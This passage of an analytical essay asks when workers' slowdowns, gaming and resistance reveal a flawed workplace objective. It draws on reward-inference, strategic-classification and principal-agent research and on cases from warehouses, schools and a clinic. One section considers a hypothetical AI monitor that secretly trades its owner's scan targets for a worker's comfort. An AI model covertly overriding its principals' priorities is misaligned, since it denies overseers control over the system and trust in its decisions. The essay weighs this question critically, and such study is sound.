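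To interpret an act, the robot needs to know what else the person could have done, and what each option would have led to. Jeon and colleagues call the link between an option and its result a grounding function, written ψ. In the simplest case, where each option has one definite result:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

C is the set of options, c is the one the person chose, and r is the reward the robot is trying to infer. The sum runs over every option c′ in C.

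Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and a person switches it off, so it stands still. She could instead have done nothing and let it carry out its plan. Standing still is worth 0 to her, and the plan is worth −2 if she cares about the rug and +2 if she doesn't. With β = 1, she would switch the robot off 88% of the time if she cares and 12% if she doesn't. If the robot had thought both equally likely, it should now be 88% sure that she cares about the rug, and it can use what it has learned in other rooms.

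A slowdown works similarly, except that the options are harder to list. The stower could keep up, making 280 scans and perhaps getting a sore shoulder. She could slow down to 240 scans, with less pain but the risk of a warning. She could also complain. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of which kind of feedback to give a meta-choice, and point out that it is informative too, because someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it or talk to it.

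Suppose a stower's slow shift has two possible explanations. If the target is hurting her, keeping up is worth −1 to her and slowing down is worth 1. If she would simply like an easier shift, keeping up is worth 0 and slowing down is worth 1. When complaining is safe, it is worth 2 to her if the target is hurting her, because it might get the target changed, and −1 if she has nothing to complain about. When complaining could get her fired, it is worth −3 under either explanation. The explanations start out equally likely, and β is 1.

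| Is complaining safe? | Chance she slows down if injured | Chance she slows down if she wants an easier shift | Probability of injury after she slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 26% | 67% | 28% |
| No | 87% | 72% | 55% |

If complaining is safe, a worker's silence about a slow shift suggests that nothing is seriously wrong. If complaining isn't safe, the slow shift is weak evidence that she is injured. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot can make worse inferences when it has to guess which options a person had and guesses wrongly. A company could easily make this mistake by believing that frightened workers feel free to complain, and then treat their silence as proof that the target is fine.

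The state in which people leave a place can also reveal what they want. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, the robot can infer that people have been avoiding it. Similarly, some of Amazon's workers sat on cases of water, and a visitor who saw the cases could infer that the stations needed chairs, even if nobody had filed a complaint.

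These inferences are about what the worker wants, which may differ from what the company wants. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that most systems affect several groups, and that how to combine their preferences ethically is an open question. The stower's sore shoulder is evidence against the company's objective only if that objective is supposed to include her health.

### When a higher number means better work

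People who raise their numbers can be harder to interpret than people who slow down, because a higher number might reflect better work. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish the two possibilities by their effects. Improvement means that a person's response to being scored causes a better true outcome. Gaming changes the score or prediction but not the outcome. For a scoring rule f and a true outcome Y, they define the improvement it encourages as:

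I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y if they had not responded]

If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement on average. Otherwise, Miller and colleagues say it encourages gaming.

Suppose a call centre starts paying a bonus for closed calls. An agent who used to close 40 calls a day now closes 52. The centre's actual goal is to resolve callers' problems, and 34 of her 40 calls used to do that.

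| | Before | After, if all the increase is gaming | After, if part of it is improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls closed | 40 | 52 | 52 |
| Calls resolved | 34 | 34 | 42 |
| Share of closed calls resolved | 85% | 65% | 81% |

If resolved calls stay at 34, all 12 extra closures are gaming. If resolved calls rise to 42, eight of the 12 are improvement and four are gaming. The share of closed calls that are resolved falls in both cases, so a manager who looked only at that share could mistake an improvement for a decline.

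The manager has to compare the result with what would have happened without the bonus, and last month's figures may not show this. If an easier batch of calls would have raised the number resolved from 34 to 39 anyway, the bonus caused only three of the extra eight. Figures from a similar team that wasn't offered the bonus would help the manager estimate this.

Outcomes can also get worse. If the agent rushes and resolves only 30 calls, Miller and colleagues' definition counts this as gaming, just as it does when outcomes stay the same. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) point out in *Causal Strategic Classification* that a real change in outcomes, for better or worse, can make a system's predictions less accurate. A monitor trained on the old records might therefore misjudge an agent who has truly improved.

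Choosing a metric that encourages improvement requires knowing what causes what. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who respond by contributing more will become better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if good engineers merely tend to contribute more. The company's existing records could look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that any general method for designing rules that encourage improvement must also solve a difficult problem of causal inference.

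Knowing whether a metric affects the outcome isn't enough to decide whether to reward it. A high customer rating doesn't cause good service, but rewarding high ratings can still improve service if earning them honestly is easier than faking them. Miller and colleagues show mathematically that this can happen when changing the cause and the metric together takes less effort than changing the metric alone.

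Whether a change counts as gaming or improvement also depends on which outcome someone, usually the system's operator, has chosen as the true one. Miller and colleagues note that calling something gaming often expresses a moral judgement from the operator's point of view. If the call centre's managers cared only about short queues, all 12 extra closures might count as improvement.

### How gaming can reveal what matters

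*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows that an institution can sometimes learn what causes good outcomes by observing how people try to raise their scores. In the paper's model, the institution publishes a scoring formula that gives each feature a weight. Each person then puts a limited amount of effort into changing whichever feature raises their score most for that effort. The institution sees the true outcomes and periodically updates the formula to fit all the data so far.

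In their example, a university finds that high-school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success. Suppose each is scored out of ten, and in the old records the two scores always match each other and the student's later success, so the university can't tell whether to count grades, cars or a mixture. It decides to count cars, and a student with a 6 for grades rents a car that scores 9.

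| Formula | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Car only | 9 |
| Half car, half grades | 7.5 |
| Grades only | 6 |

If the student's success is 6, only the formula based on grades fits. The student rented the car to get a better score, with no intention of helping the university, but the rental broke the correlation that had made the two features impossible to separate.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that, with enough people, the institution can accurately estimate the true weight of every feature that many people have changed. In the most favourable case, its maximum error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so four times as many people would halve it. As the formula becomes more accurate, it rewards gaming less and real improvement more.

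This result supports reading resistance as evidence of a flawed objective, but it requires the institution to observe true outcomes, which is a demanding condition. A call centre could learn from its agents' gaming if it checked whether callers' problems were resolved. If it recorded only closed calls, it would just see performance rise.

The changes to features must also be real. If the student forges a 9 for grades, arrives in a car that scores 6 and then achieves a 6, only the car formula fits, so the university wrongly concludes that the car predicts achievement and grades do not. Similarly, if warehouse workers scan printed barcodes instead of visiting shelves, the data might suggest that visiting the right shelf has little to do with finding the right item.

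Finally, the institution learns only about features that people change. Suppose speed and accuracy both matter, but accuracy matters twice as much. If a company starts by rewarding speed more, everyone may work only on speed, and the company will learn that speed matters. It would then give accuracy no weight, and never discover its value, if it used one common way of choosing between formulas that fit the data equally well. Bechavod and colleagues solve this by putting a large weight on features that nobody has yet changed. In a workplace, this would mean experimenting with people's pay. Workers who knew that the monitor was learning from them also might not respond as the researchers assume.

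The model doesn't cover people who deliberately lower their scores, but a slowdown can also break the correlation between a metric and the outcome it is meant to track. If scans fall by a fifth but the number of properly stored items doesn't, some of the scans weren't helping to store items properly.

### Resistance as a diagnostic of power

Anthropologists have also debated what resistance is evidence of. In *The Romance of Resistance*, Lila Abu-Lughod (1990) proposed using resistance "as a diagnostic of power". The philosopher Michel Foucault had written that "where there is power, there is resistance." She reversed the idea, using resistance to find where power is and how it works.

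Her evidence came from the Awlad 'Ali, a Bedouin community in Egypt's Western Desert that she first lived with in the late 1970s. The women covered for one another's secret trips to healers and friends, and put out their cigarettes when children warned that men were coming. Several told stories of fighting arranged marriages. One old woman recalled that, as a girl, she had tipped a pot of black tent dye over her face, hair and hands to avoid marrying a cousin. She eventually got her way. These acts show fairly precisely where male relatives held power, namely over the women's movements, daily habits and marriages.

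How workers get around a monitoring system can be just as informative. Covering for a colleague's bathroom break suggests a problem with the limit on time between scans, and logging out to avoid a bad route suggests a problem with how the software assigns routes. A monitor that reported both only as "irregular activity" would omit the most useful evidence, which is what workers were trying to avoid in each case.

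But finding out where a rule constrains people doesn't settle whether the rule is wrong. The Bedouin women evaded some of the restrictions that came with the separation of the sexes, but they supported the separation itself and fiercely protected their separate world. A warehouse worker can likewise dodge a safety check while agreeing that the warehouse needs one.

People may also fail to resist the things that affect them most. By the 1980s, young Bedouin women were defying their elders by buying negligees and cosmetics. Abu-Lughod argues that this drew them into a new dependence on husbands with money, and that they were scarcely aware of it. If she is right, a monitoring system that looked for problems only where people resisted would find the elders' rules but miss the dependence.

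She also criticised scholars, including herself, for romanticising resistance by treating every instance as a sign that power was failing and the human spirit would not submit. She warned against crediting the women with a feminist politics that was not part of their experience. A monitor's builders could similarly romanticise workers by treating a stower who wants to finish a conversation as a critic of the target.

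### When everything looks like resistance

In *On Resisting Resistance*, the anthropologist Michael Brown (1996) said his colleagues were finding resistance "almost everywhere". In an issue of a leading journal that he picked more or less at random, about half the essays had the word in their titles or subheadings. He argued that using the concept so indiscriminately made it less useful for analysis, and that it appealed to scholars partly because it let them display moral fervour.

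Brown had spent five years studying, on and off, Americans who practise channelling, in which a medium claims to speak for a spirit. Women outnumbered men by as much as two to one, so he could easily have described the practice as resistance to male domination. But the practitioners steadfastly rejected that reading, and many of the women told him they wanted to explore masculine energies or transcend gender altogether. If he had still described it that way, *Conceptualizing Resistance* would classify the practice as resistance that an observer recognised but nobody intended.

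Brown also criticized his own earlier work on the Ashaninka, an Amazonian people, some of whom joined a guerrilla uprising in Peru in 1965. He regretted that an inspiring story of resistance had distracted him from the content of their prophecies. That story also fitted awkwardly with other Ashaninkas having helped the army hunt down the guerrillas. Workers in a warehouse may be divided too, with some stowers slowing down because the target is too high, while others resent them for it and would happily keep the target.

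Asking people what they are doing is a good check on an observer's theory, but it works less well when the observer can punish them. The channellers had little to lose by correcting Brown. The Malaysian women who delayed transplanting rice had good reasons to tell the farmers they were merely busy, and a stower may have good reasons to blame her scanner.

If an observation is evidence for a hypothesis, its absence must be evidence against that hypothesis. In the example at the start of this section, a slow shift with heavy stock raises the probability that the target is bad from 20% to 60%, so a shift at normal speed with heavy stock must lower it, in this case to 10%. If builders can't name any pattern of work that would make them more confident in the target, they have no reason to become less confident after a slow week.

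## Which objective the evidence is about

If the builders can name such a pattern and the records fit it, with stowers slowing down for heavy stock and keeping pace for light stock, they have good reason to doubt the target of 280 scans an hour. They still don't know what, if anything, is wrong with it. "The objective is flawed" can mean three different things, and the same slow shifts could also occur if the objective is not flawed but the stowers and the warehouse's managers want different things.

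| Claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The metric misses something the employer wants | Scans rise, but more items end up on the wrong shelves | The metric and the employer's real results move apart, and the employer would change the metric if it knew |
| The employer's goal ignores a cost to workers | The goods are stored well, but stowers injure their shoulders | Injuries, sick leave or resignations rise with the target, and pay doesn't already compensate for them |
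| The employer's goal ignores a cost to third parties | A clinic sees more patients but treats them worse | Outcomes for those people, which records of work rarely include |
| Nothing is flawed, and interests conflict | A healthy stower would rather chat | The deviation benefits the worker at the employer's expense, and a search for hidden costs finds none |

An employer has a selfish reason to fix a bad metric. It may have no such reason to fix a target that injures people if those people can be replaced cheaply. Results can therefore show that a metric is bad, but the two claims about ignored costs also require a judgement about whose costs the employer should count.

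### Watching one person and serving another

Most research on learning rewards from behaviour assumes that the robot serves the person it watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) built this assumption into a model now often called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should learn to help her get it, not to want coffee for itself.

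The human and the robot share a reward, so the human has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person can make two items, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that saw this might make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips but shows the robot that she wants both.

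Later work has kept the shared reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to a much larger set of possible goals, and in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) the human and the robot both still work towards the human's objective.

A monitor watches the stower but works for the warehouse. If it treated her as the human in an assistance game, it would learn that she wants an easier shift and try to give her one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this game with economic models of employers and employees, in which the two sides' aims diverge because employees have their own desires. The stower's acts are primarily evidence of her own interests. They are evidence of a fault in the warehouse's objective only if whatever made her deviate is something the warehouse also wants or should take into account.

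Some deviations make this premise more plausible than others. Suppose an act is worth s × V + P to the stower, where V is its value to the warehouse, s is how much she cares about that value, and P covers everything else, including effort, pain and pay. If she slows down to chat, P alone can explain her choice, so we learn nothing about V. Now suppose she stops to untangle a badly packed pallet, and the effort and lost bonus are as bad to her as losing $4. P is then −4, and she would do it only if s × V were greater than 4, so she must think it helps the warehouse. Deviations that take extra effort or reduce the worker's pay are therefore better evidence about the employer's goals than those that make her day easier. The inference still fails if she did it as a favour to a friend at the next station, or if she is wrong about what helps.

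Workers differ in how far they share their employers' goals. In interviews for *AI in the Workplace* (2026), all the healthcare workers described their institution's goal as the best possible patient care, though one was more interested in research. Five restaurant workers said their goals matched their employers' because they were passionate about food and serving customers. One IT worker complained that AI was pushing everyone in a single direction. These are small numbers, and much of the research on algorithmic control assumes that workers' and managers' interests conflict. Cheon and Erickson explain that this research draws on an idea of control as managers' attempts to handle such conflicts.

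### How effort drifts without a protest

A metric can do damage even if no worker objects to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides her effort among several tasks. In a version with two tasks, the employer can measure only one of them, and pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured effort. The worker chooses her efforts t₁ and t₂ to maximise

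α × t₁ − C(t₁, t₂)

where t₁ is the measured effort and C is what the effort costs her. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people enjoying work up to a point, so she may put effort into both tasks for a fixed wage alone.

Suppose a stower on a fixed wage willingly puts four units of effort into scanning and four into unmeasured care, such as untangling pallets and double-checking shelves. Let a and b be the changes in her scanning and care effort, and let their cost to her, in money terms, be ½(a² + b² + ab). The last term means that working harder at one task makes the other more tiring. If she earns a bonus of α per unit of scanning effort, her best choice is a = 4α/3 and b = −2α/3, so she scans more and takes less care. The warehouse needs both kinds of work, so let the value of her work to the warehouse be 10√(t₁ × t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are her total scanning and care effort.

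| Bonus per unit of scanning | Effort on scanning | Effort on unmeasured care | Value to the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | $40.00 |
| $1.50 | 6 | 3 | $42.40 |
| $3.00 | 8 | 2 | $40.00 |
| $4.50 | 10 | 1 | $31.60 |

A small bonus helps a little, ignoring its cost. As the bonus grows, scanning keeps increasing but the work becomes less valuable. The stower hasn't slowed down, broken a rule or falsified anything, and she may well like the bonus. A company that waited for resistance before questioning its metric would think the scheme was a success.

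How much effort shifts away from the unmeasured task depends on how the tasks compete. If untangling pallets made scanning less tiring, a bonus for scanning would increase both. But if a unit of effort is equally tiring whichever task the worker spends it on, even a tiny bonus drives the unmeasured effort to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home-remodelling contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose courtesy and attention to detail aren't. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract in their model is a fixed wage with no bonus.

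They also recommend grouping easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. A warehouse could pay one person a fixed wage to sort out pallets, so that another person would no longer have to neglect the pallets to keep up their scan rate.

### What fills the gaps in a written objective

The warehouse could add pallets to its objective, but it could never list everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward function to a contract. People leave things out of contracts because they can't foresee every circumstance, because drafting is expensive, or because nobody could verify whether some conditions were met. Even a simple agreement to deliver peas next Tuesday may not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

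Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. The contract doesn't mention the vase in her path, but she walks around it because she expects to lose money, reputation or peace of mind if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. They argue that law and custom fill the gaps in the worker's contract with implied terms, and that AI systems will need some way to learn such terms too.

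Implied terms also limit what an employer can demand. The worker doesn't have to finish moving the boxes if the employer locks her out. A target of 280 scans an hour could have an implied exception for unusually heavy stock. One stower's slow shift is poor evidence of such an exception, since it mostly shows what she wants. But if supervisors, experienced stowers and other warehouses all treat a slower pace as normal for heavy stock, the exception is probably a shared rule. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat predicting a community's rules as a separate problem from learning individuals' preferences.

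It is also a hard problem. They point out that breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but not if the patients believe the vase is sacred. They offer no working system that can tell the difference. Customs can also be harmful. In a trade where everyone works through injuries, a system that used this custom to fill the gap in its objective would cause more injuries. Some gaps are also deliberate. A warehouse that knows about the injuries may leave them out of its objective because it doesn't want them counted.

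### The pharmacist's appointments

The case of Lannie Duong, the pharmacist whose employer timed her appointments, is hard because all four claims could fit it. ABC News reports that managers told her to spend less time with patients. Duong said the pressure left her feeling "almost completely hopeless". She went on medical leave, began helping to organise a union, and says she lost her job after the leave. The story includes no response from the employer and no information about how her patients fared.

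The metric may have been unfair by the clinic's own standards. Suppose appointments take 15 minutes without an interpreter and 25 with one. A pharmacist who needs interpreters for 60% of her patients would average 21 minutes, while an equally quick colleague who needs them for 10% would average 16. If the clinic wants to know who works efficiently, it should compare appointments with interpreters separately from those without.

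The clinic might instead want as many appointments as possible, perhaps because it gets paid for each one. Minutes per appointment would then be a reasonable metric, but rushed consultations would harm patients. To show this harm, someone would need to check whether patients with shorter appointments had more medication errors or worse blood pressure. Longer appointments can also do harm if they make other patients wait weeks to be seen.

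Duong's distress and medical leave are evidence of harm to her, and would be stronger evidence if her colleagues had similar experiences. She hoped others would speak up too, but says that "didn't really pan out". They may have been content with the targets, or afraid to object. She may also have spent longer with patients than they needed, in which case she and the clinic simply disagreed about how she should work. Her persistence under pressure makes it more likely that she thought the time mattered, but only patients' results could show whether she was right.

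### Scores lifted over the pass mark

A study of New York schools did measure what happened to the people whom rule-breaking was apparently meant to help. High-school pupils in New York had to pass a set of Regents exams to graduate, and for years teachers at their own schools graded the papers. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found suspiciously few scores just below the pass marks and too many at or just above them. They estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers in New York City raised about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or around 6% of all core exams.

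The teachers don't seem to have inflated scores for their own benefit. The rate was almost the same in schools that had missed federal standards the year before (44.1%) as in those that had met them (43.8%). In an experiment that linked staff bonuses partly to exam results, the rate was slightly lower in schools that could earn the bonus (41.3%) than in those that couldn't (44.2%). Dee and colleagues suggest that altruism was an important motive, with teachers sparing pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. They reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations, and had no data on which teachers graded which papers.

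The state banned schools from rescoring near misses in 2011, and by 2013 teachers from other schools graded all the city's exams. The manipulation disappeared. Dee and colleagues then compared changes in the later records of pupils near the pass mark with changes among pupils who had scored higher. Their estimates imply roughly the following for every 100 pupils whose scores teachers would have lifted under the old system:

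| Pupils | What happened without a lifted score |
|---|---|
| 50 | They retook the exam, passed and graduated anyway |
| 23 | They didn't graduate, but wouldn't have graduated with a lifted score either |
| 17 | They didn't graduate, but would have with a lifted score |
| 10 | They retook the exam, passed and went on to advanced courses they would otherwise have missed |

The figure of 10 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 5. Still, raising scores seems to have helped some pupils and harmed others, who passed without earning it and so never had to master the basics.

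The teachers' behaviour is therefore good evidence that they thought the pass mark was too harsh on pupils, but weaker evidence that they were right. The 17 lost diplomas support the claim that the rule harmed third parties, but ten pupils learned more because of the same rule. The study couldn't measure whether lifted scores made diplomas less informative to colleges and employers. Teachers also lifted a smaller share of near misses for pupils with poor behaviour or many absences.

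The teachers reported false scores, whatever their motives. The state had good reason to stop them, and it could have done that and also reconsidered how much should depend on the difference between 64 and 65.

### A stower who would rather chat

Suppose a healthy stower could comfortably scan 280 items an hour but averages 240 because she likes talking to a friend. The extra effort of working faster doesn't show that the warehouse's goal is flawed, because wages are supposed to compensate for ordinary effort. If it did, nearly every target would be flawed, since most people would sometimes rather do less. The goal would have to ignore a burden that her pay and the terms she accepted don't already cover, such as an injury nobody warned her about.

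We can learn little from her slow shifts about how much an easier pace is worth to her. Suppose the risk of a warning is as bad to her as losing $5, and each slow shift costs the warehouse $30. She will slow down whether an easier shift is worth $10 to her because she enjoys chatting or $50 because her shoulder hurts. We learn only that it is worth more than $5. If we count her gains and the warehouse's losses equally, the slower pace is justified if it is worth $50 to her, but not if it is worth $10.

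The warehouse could learn more by asking whether she would accept $30 less per shift in return for a target of 240. She would refuse if she only wanted to chat, and accept if the pain were bad enough. But a worker who can't afford to lose $30 might refuse even if she were in pain, and it would be unfair to make an injured worker pay for a safe pace.

The stower may not even endorse her own choice to chat. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, shows that when people give in to temptation, a system that ignores this cannot recover what they would prefer beforehand. Choices that restrict a person's later options are more informative about that preference. If the stower asks to work at the other end of the aisle from her friend, she probably wants to chat less than she does.

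### Whether a monitor owes weight to interests its owner left out

Suppose investigators establish that the target is injuring stowers, but the warehouse has told the monitor's builders to maximise scans. One argument for still giving weight to the injuries is that an AI system affects people other than its owner. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a system works well when it responds to the needs of both its users and society, under principles that ideally come from a fair public process. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise define misalignment by the welfare of all the "relevant humans", including others the system affects.

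A human supervisor who sees a stower wince might quietly relax the target. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that when AI took over part of managers' coordinating role, workers had fewer conversations in which to raise concerns, and it became harder to depart from the system's instructions. An employer that replaces supervisors with a monitor could therefore stop taking workers' pain into account without deciding to.

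But an agent normally owes loyalty to its principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law of agency protects outsiders mainly by means other than loyalty, such as holding principals liable for what their agents do. If the monitor secretly traded scans for the stower's comfort, the warehouse would be liable for decisions it didn't know about. Descriptions of whom an AI system serves may also leave the stower out. For example, Anthropic lists the principals of its model Claude as Anthropic, the operators who build on it and the end users. A stower whose scans Claude scored for a warehouse would be none of these.

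If the stower were also a principal, the system would need a rule for combining her interests with the warehouse's. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes two common ones, maximising the total benefit and maximising the benefit of whoever is worst off.

| Target | Value to the warehouse | Value to the stower | Total | Worst-off party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
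| 280 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 240 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 4 |

Maximising the total means choosing 280, but protecting the worst off means choosing 240. No amount of scan data could show which rule is right. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. Builders who chose a monitor's weights privately would skip that task.

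The law already settles some of this, because an employer may owe its workers a safe workplace whatever it tells a monitor to maximise. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal for "Law-Following AIs" that would refuse to break the law even if their principals ordered it. Such a system could decline to enforce an unlawful pace of work without deciding for itself how to weigh the objectives.

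The objection about loyalty applies strongly to a monitor that secretly changes its owner's priorities, but only weakly to one that tells the warehouse about the injuries. A loyal human agent would pass on such information, and the warehouse may need it to obey the law. But a report will change little if the warehouse already knows about the injuries, has decided to accept them, and isn't breaking the law.

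## How to tell the readings apart

Before a monitor can tell the warehouse that its target is injuring people, somebody has to establish that injury is the reason for the slow shifts. Nobody can establish this from a scan log alone, however long it is. In the earlier example of a stower with 70 slow shifts out of 100, a sore shoulder and a preference for idling explain the log equally well, because her choices depend only on how much more she values one pace than the other.

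### What behaviour alone cannot settle

The problem extends beyond pain and idleness. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, R, which describes what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. A pair fits her behaviour, π, if p(R) = π.

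Even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation couldn't work out her reward function from her behaviour alone, so the difficulty isn't a shortage of data. Every possible reward function fits her behaviour when combined with some planner (a rule that turns a reward function into actions), because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

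Suppose a stower works slowly when the stock is heavy and fast when it is light. These four explanations all predict exactly the same shifts:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid pain | Sensibly |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habit |
| To do whatever she in fact does, for its own sake | Perfectly |
| As much pain as possible | By always picking the option she likes least |

Most people would dismiss the last three explanations as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity doesn't justify doing so. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The second and third explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, because they do little more than copy the behaviour. The fourth is nearly as simple as the first, since it only reverses both the reward and the planner.

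A realistic account of a person is probably more complicated than any of these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to specify the size of each bias. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest.

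A company that wants to help the stower has to pick one of the four explanations, and the first and fourth would lead it to do opposite things. If it only wanted to forecast next week's scans, any of the four would do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, draws a comparison with scientific theories, where it often doesn't matter which of two theories you use if they always make the same predictions.

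People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. One might be that people usually try to avoid pain and don't systematically choose what they like least. The builders of a monitor have to supply assumptions like this themselves. With them, they can rule out the absurd explanations and may be able to tell pain from idleness, because the two predict different behaviour once conditions change.

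### When complaining only looks safe

The builders also need to know which options a worker had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, without noticing a cheaper pack that held more. A robot that assumes she saw both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

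A monitor could make the same mistake about complaints. In the earlier example, a stower could keep up, slow down or complain. Suppose complaining could get her fired, but the monitor's builders believe the company's promise that it won't. The builders initially consider injury and a wish for an easier shift equally likely, and they treat each shift as a separate choice.

| Slow shifts without a complaint | Probability of injury, if the builders know complaining is dangerous | Probability of injury, if they think it is safe |
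|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 28% |
| 3 | 63% | 6% |
| 5 | 71% | 1% |

After five shifts, the builders who trust the promise are almost certain that she isn't injured, when they should think she probably is. Collecting data from more shifts would only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

Mistakes about people's options aren't always this harmful. Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in which a person chose the best route from one set and a robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. In a typical trial, the mistake didn't make the robot perform any worse. But some losses were very large, especially when the robot wrongly counted the best route among the person's options and left out routes she did have. In the most extreme cases, her choice looks like the worst available for what she wants, so the robot infers that she wants the opposite.

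Some mistakes are easy to catch. If the person does something the robot's assumptions rule out, those assumptions must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default. A stower's silence doesn't expose a mistake in this way, so the company would have to check what happened to the last few people who complained.

### Changing the conditions to learn more

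A warehouse that never changes its policy may not learn much, however much data it collects. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers who decide where to patrol and poachers who react. The paper proves that in some games, the leader can't learn enough to choose a good policy by watching responses to a single fixed policy, no matter how many responses it sees. Two followers with different aims may respond the same way to that policy but differently to another.

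Their solution is for the leader to try various policies that should produce informative responses. The leader's expected loss from misunderstanding the follower then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of interactions, so four times as many interactions would halve it. They tested the method on artificial games and a simulation of wildlife protection. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because the method assumes that the follower chooses in a noisy-rational way.

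Under the same assumption, the warehouse could test whether pain or idleness explains the stower's 70 slow shifts by giving her a lifting table. If her shoulder was the problem and the table removes the strain, she should be slow on only about 12% of shifts. If she just likes an idle shift, she should still be slow on 70%. Suppose she is slow on two of her next ten shifts. That result is about 160 times as probable under the pain explanation as under the idleness explanation, whereas the 100 shifts without the table couldn't favour either one.

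### Signs in ordinary records

Most employers will start with the records they already have. Earlier researchers usually detected gaming from patterns in reported results, according to Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*. The suspicious strings of test answers in Chicago were one such pattern. Others are more common in workplaces:

| Sign | What it makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
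|---|---|---|
| Results pile up exactly at the target | Random variation, which wouldn't favour a number that managers picked | Padding, or honest effort that stops at the target |
| Activity surges just before a deadline | Activity that simply follows the needs of the job | Padding, procrastination, or work that really does arrive late in the month |
| Many people change pace at the same time | Unrelated accidents, or unrelated decisions to shirk | A broken conveyor, a shared hardship or an organised protest |
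| The metric stops tracking real results once the employer rewards it | A metric that still works as intended | Padding, neglect of unmeasured work, or a change in the work itself |

The first three signs are mainly evidence against the noise reading. They don't show whether the cause is misbehaviour or a flawed target, because people may pad their numbers to evade a fair rule or to cope with a bad one.

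The last sign says more about the metric, but somebody has to measure real results to see it. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke wrote about how organisations can discover over time that people are gaming a measure, and then revise it. To see what such an organisation might notice, suppose each stower's recorded scans are the sum of V, the items she properly stores, and G, the scans she adds by tricks. If V and G are unrelated, the correlation between recorded scans and properly stored items is

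σ_V / √(σ_V² + σ_G²)

where σ_V and σ_G are the standard deviations of V and G across stowers. Before the warehouse rewards scans, nobody bothers with tricks, so the correlation is 1. If the warehouse then pays a bonus and G comes to vary as much as V, the correlation falls to about 0.71.

A manager who checked only the correlation could still miss a lot of gaming. If every stower adds exactly 30 false scans an hour, G doesn't vary, and the correlation stays at 1 even though every score is wrong. The manager would have to notice that average scans rose by 30 while the number of properly stored items stayed the same. The correlation can also fall when nobody is gaming. If all the stowers work at close to 280, their real output varies so little that ordinary recording errors will hide most of the variation.

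### An AI quota cut in half

A more direct approach is to loosen a target for some people and observe which activity disappears and whether real results change. One company accidentally ran this kind of relaxation test.

The company, which Gong and colleagues call MedTech Corp to protect its identity, makes medical devices in China. In March 2025 it gave about 5,000 staff in sales, research, technical support and administration an AI assistant that could search its internal documents. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. Management then required everyone to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Staff got a warning the first time they missed the quota, and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly.

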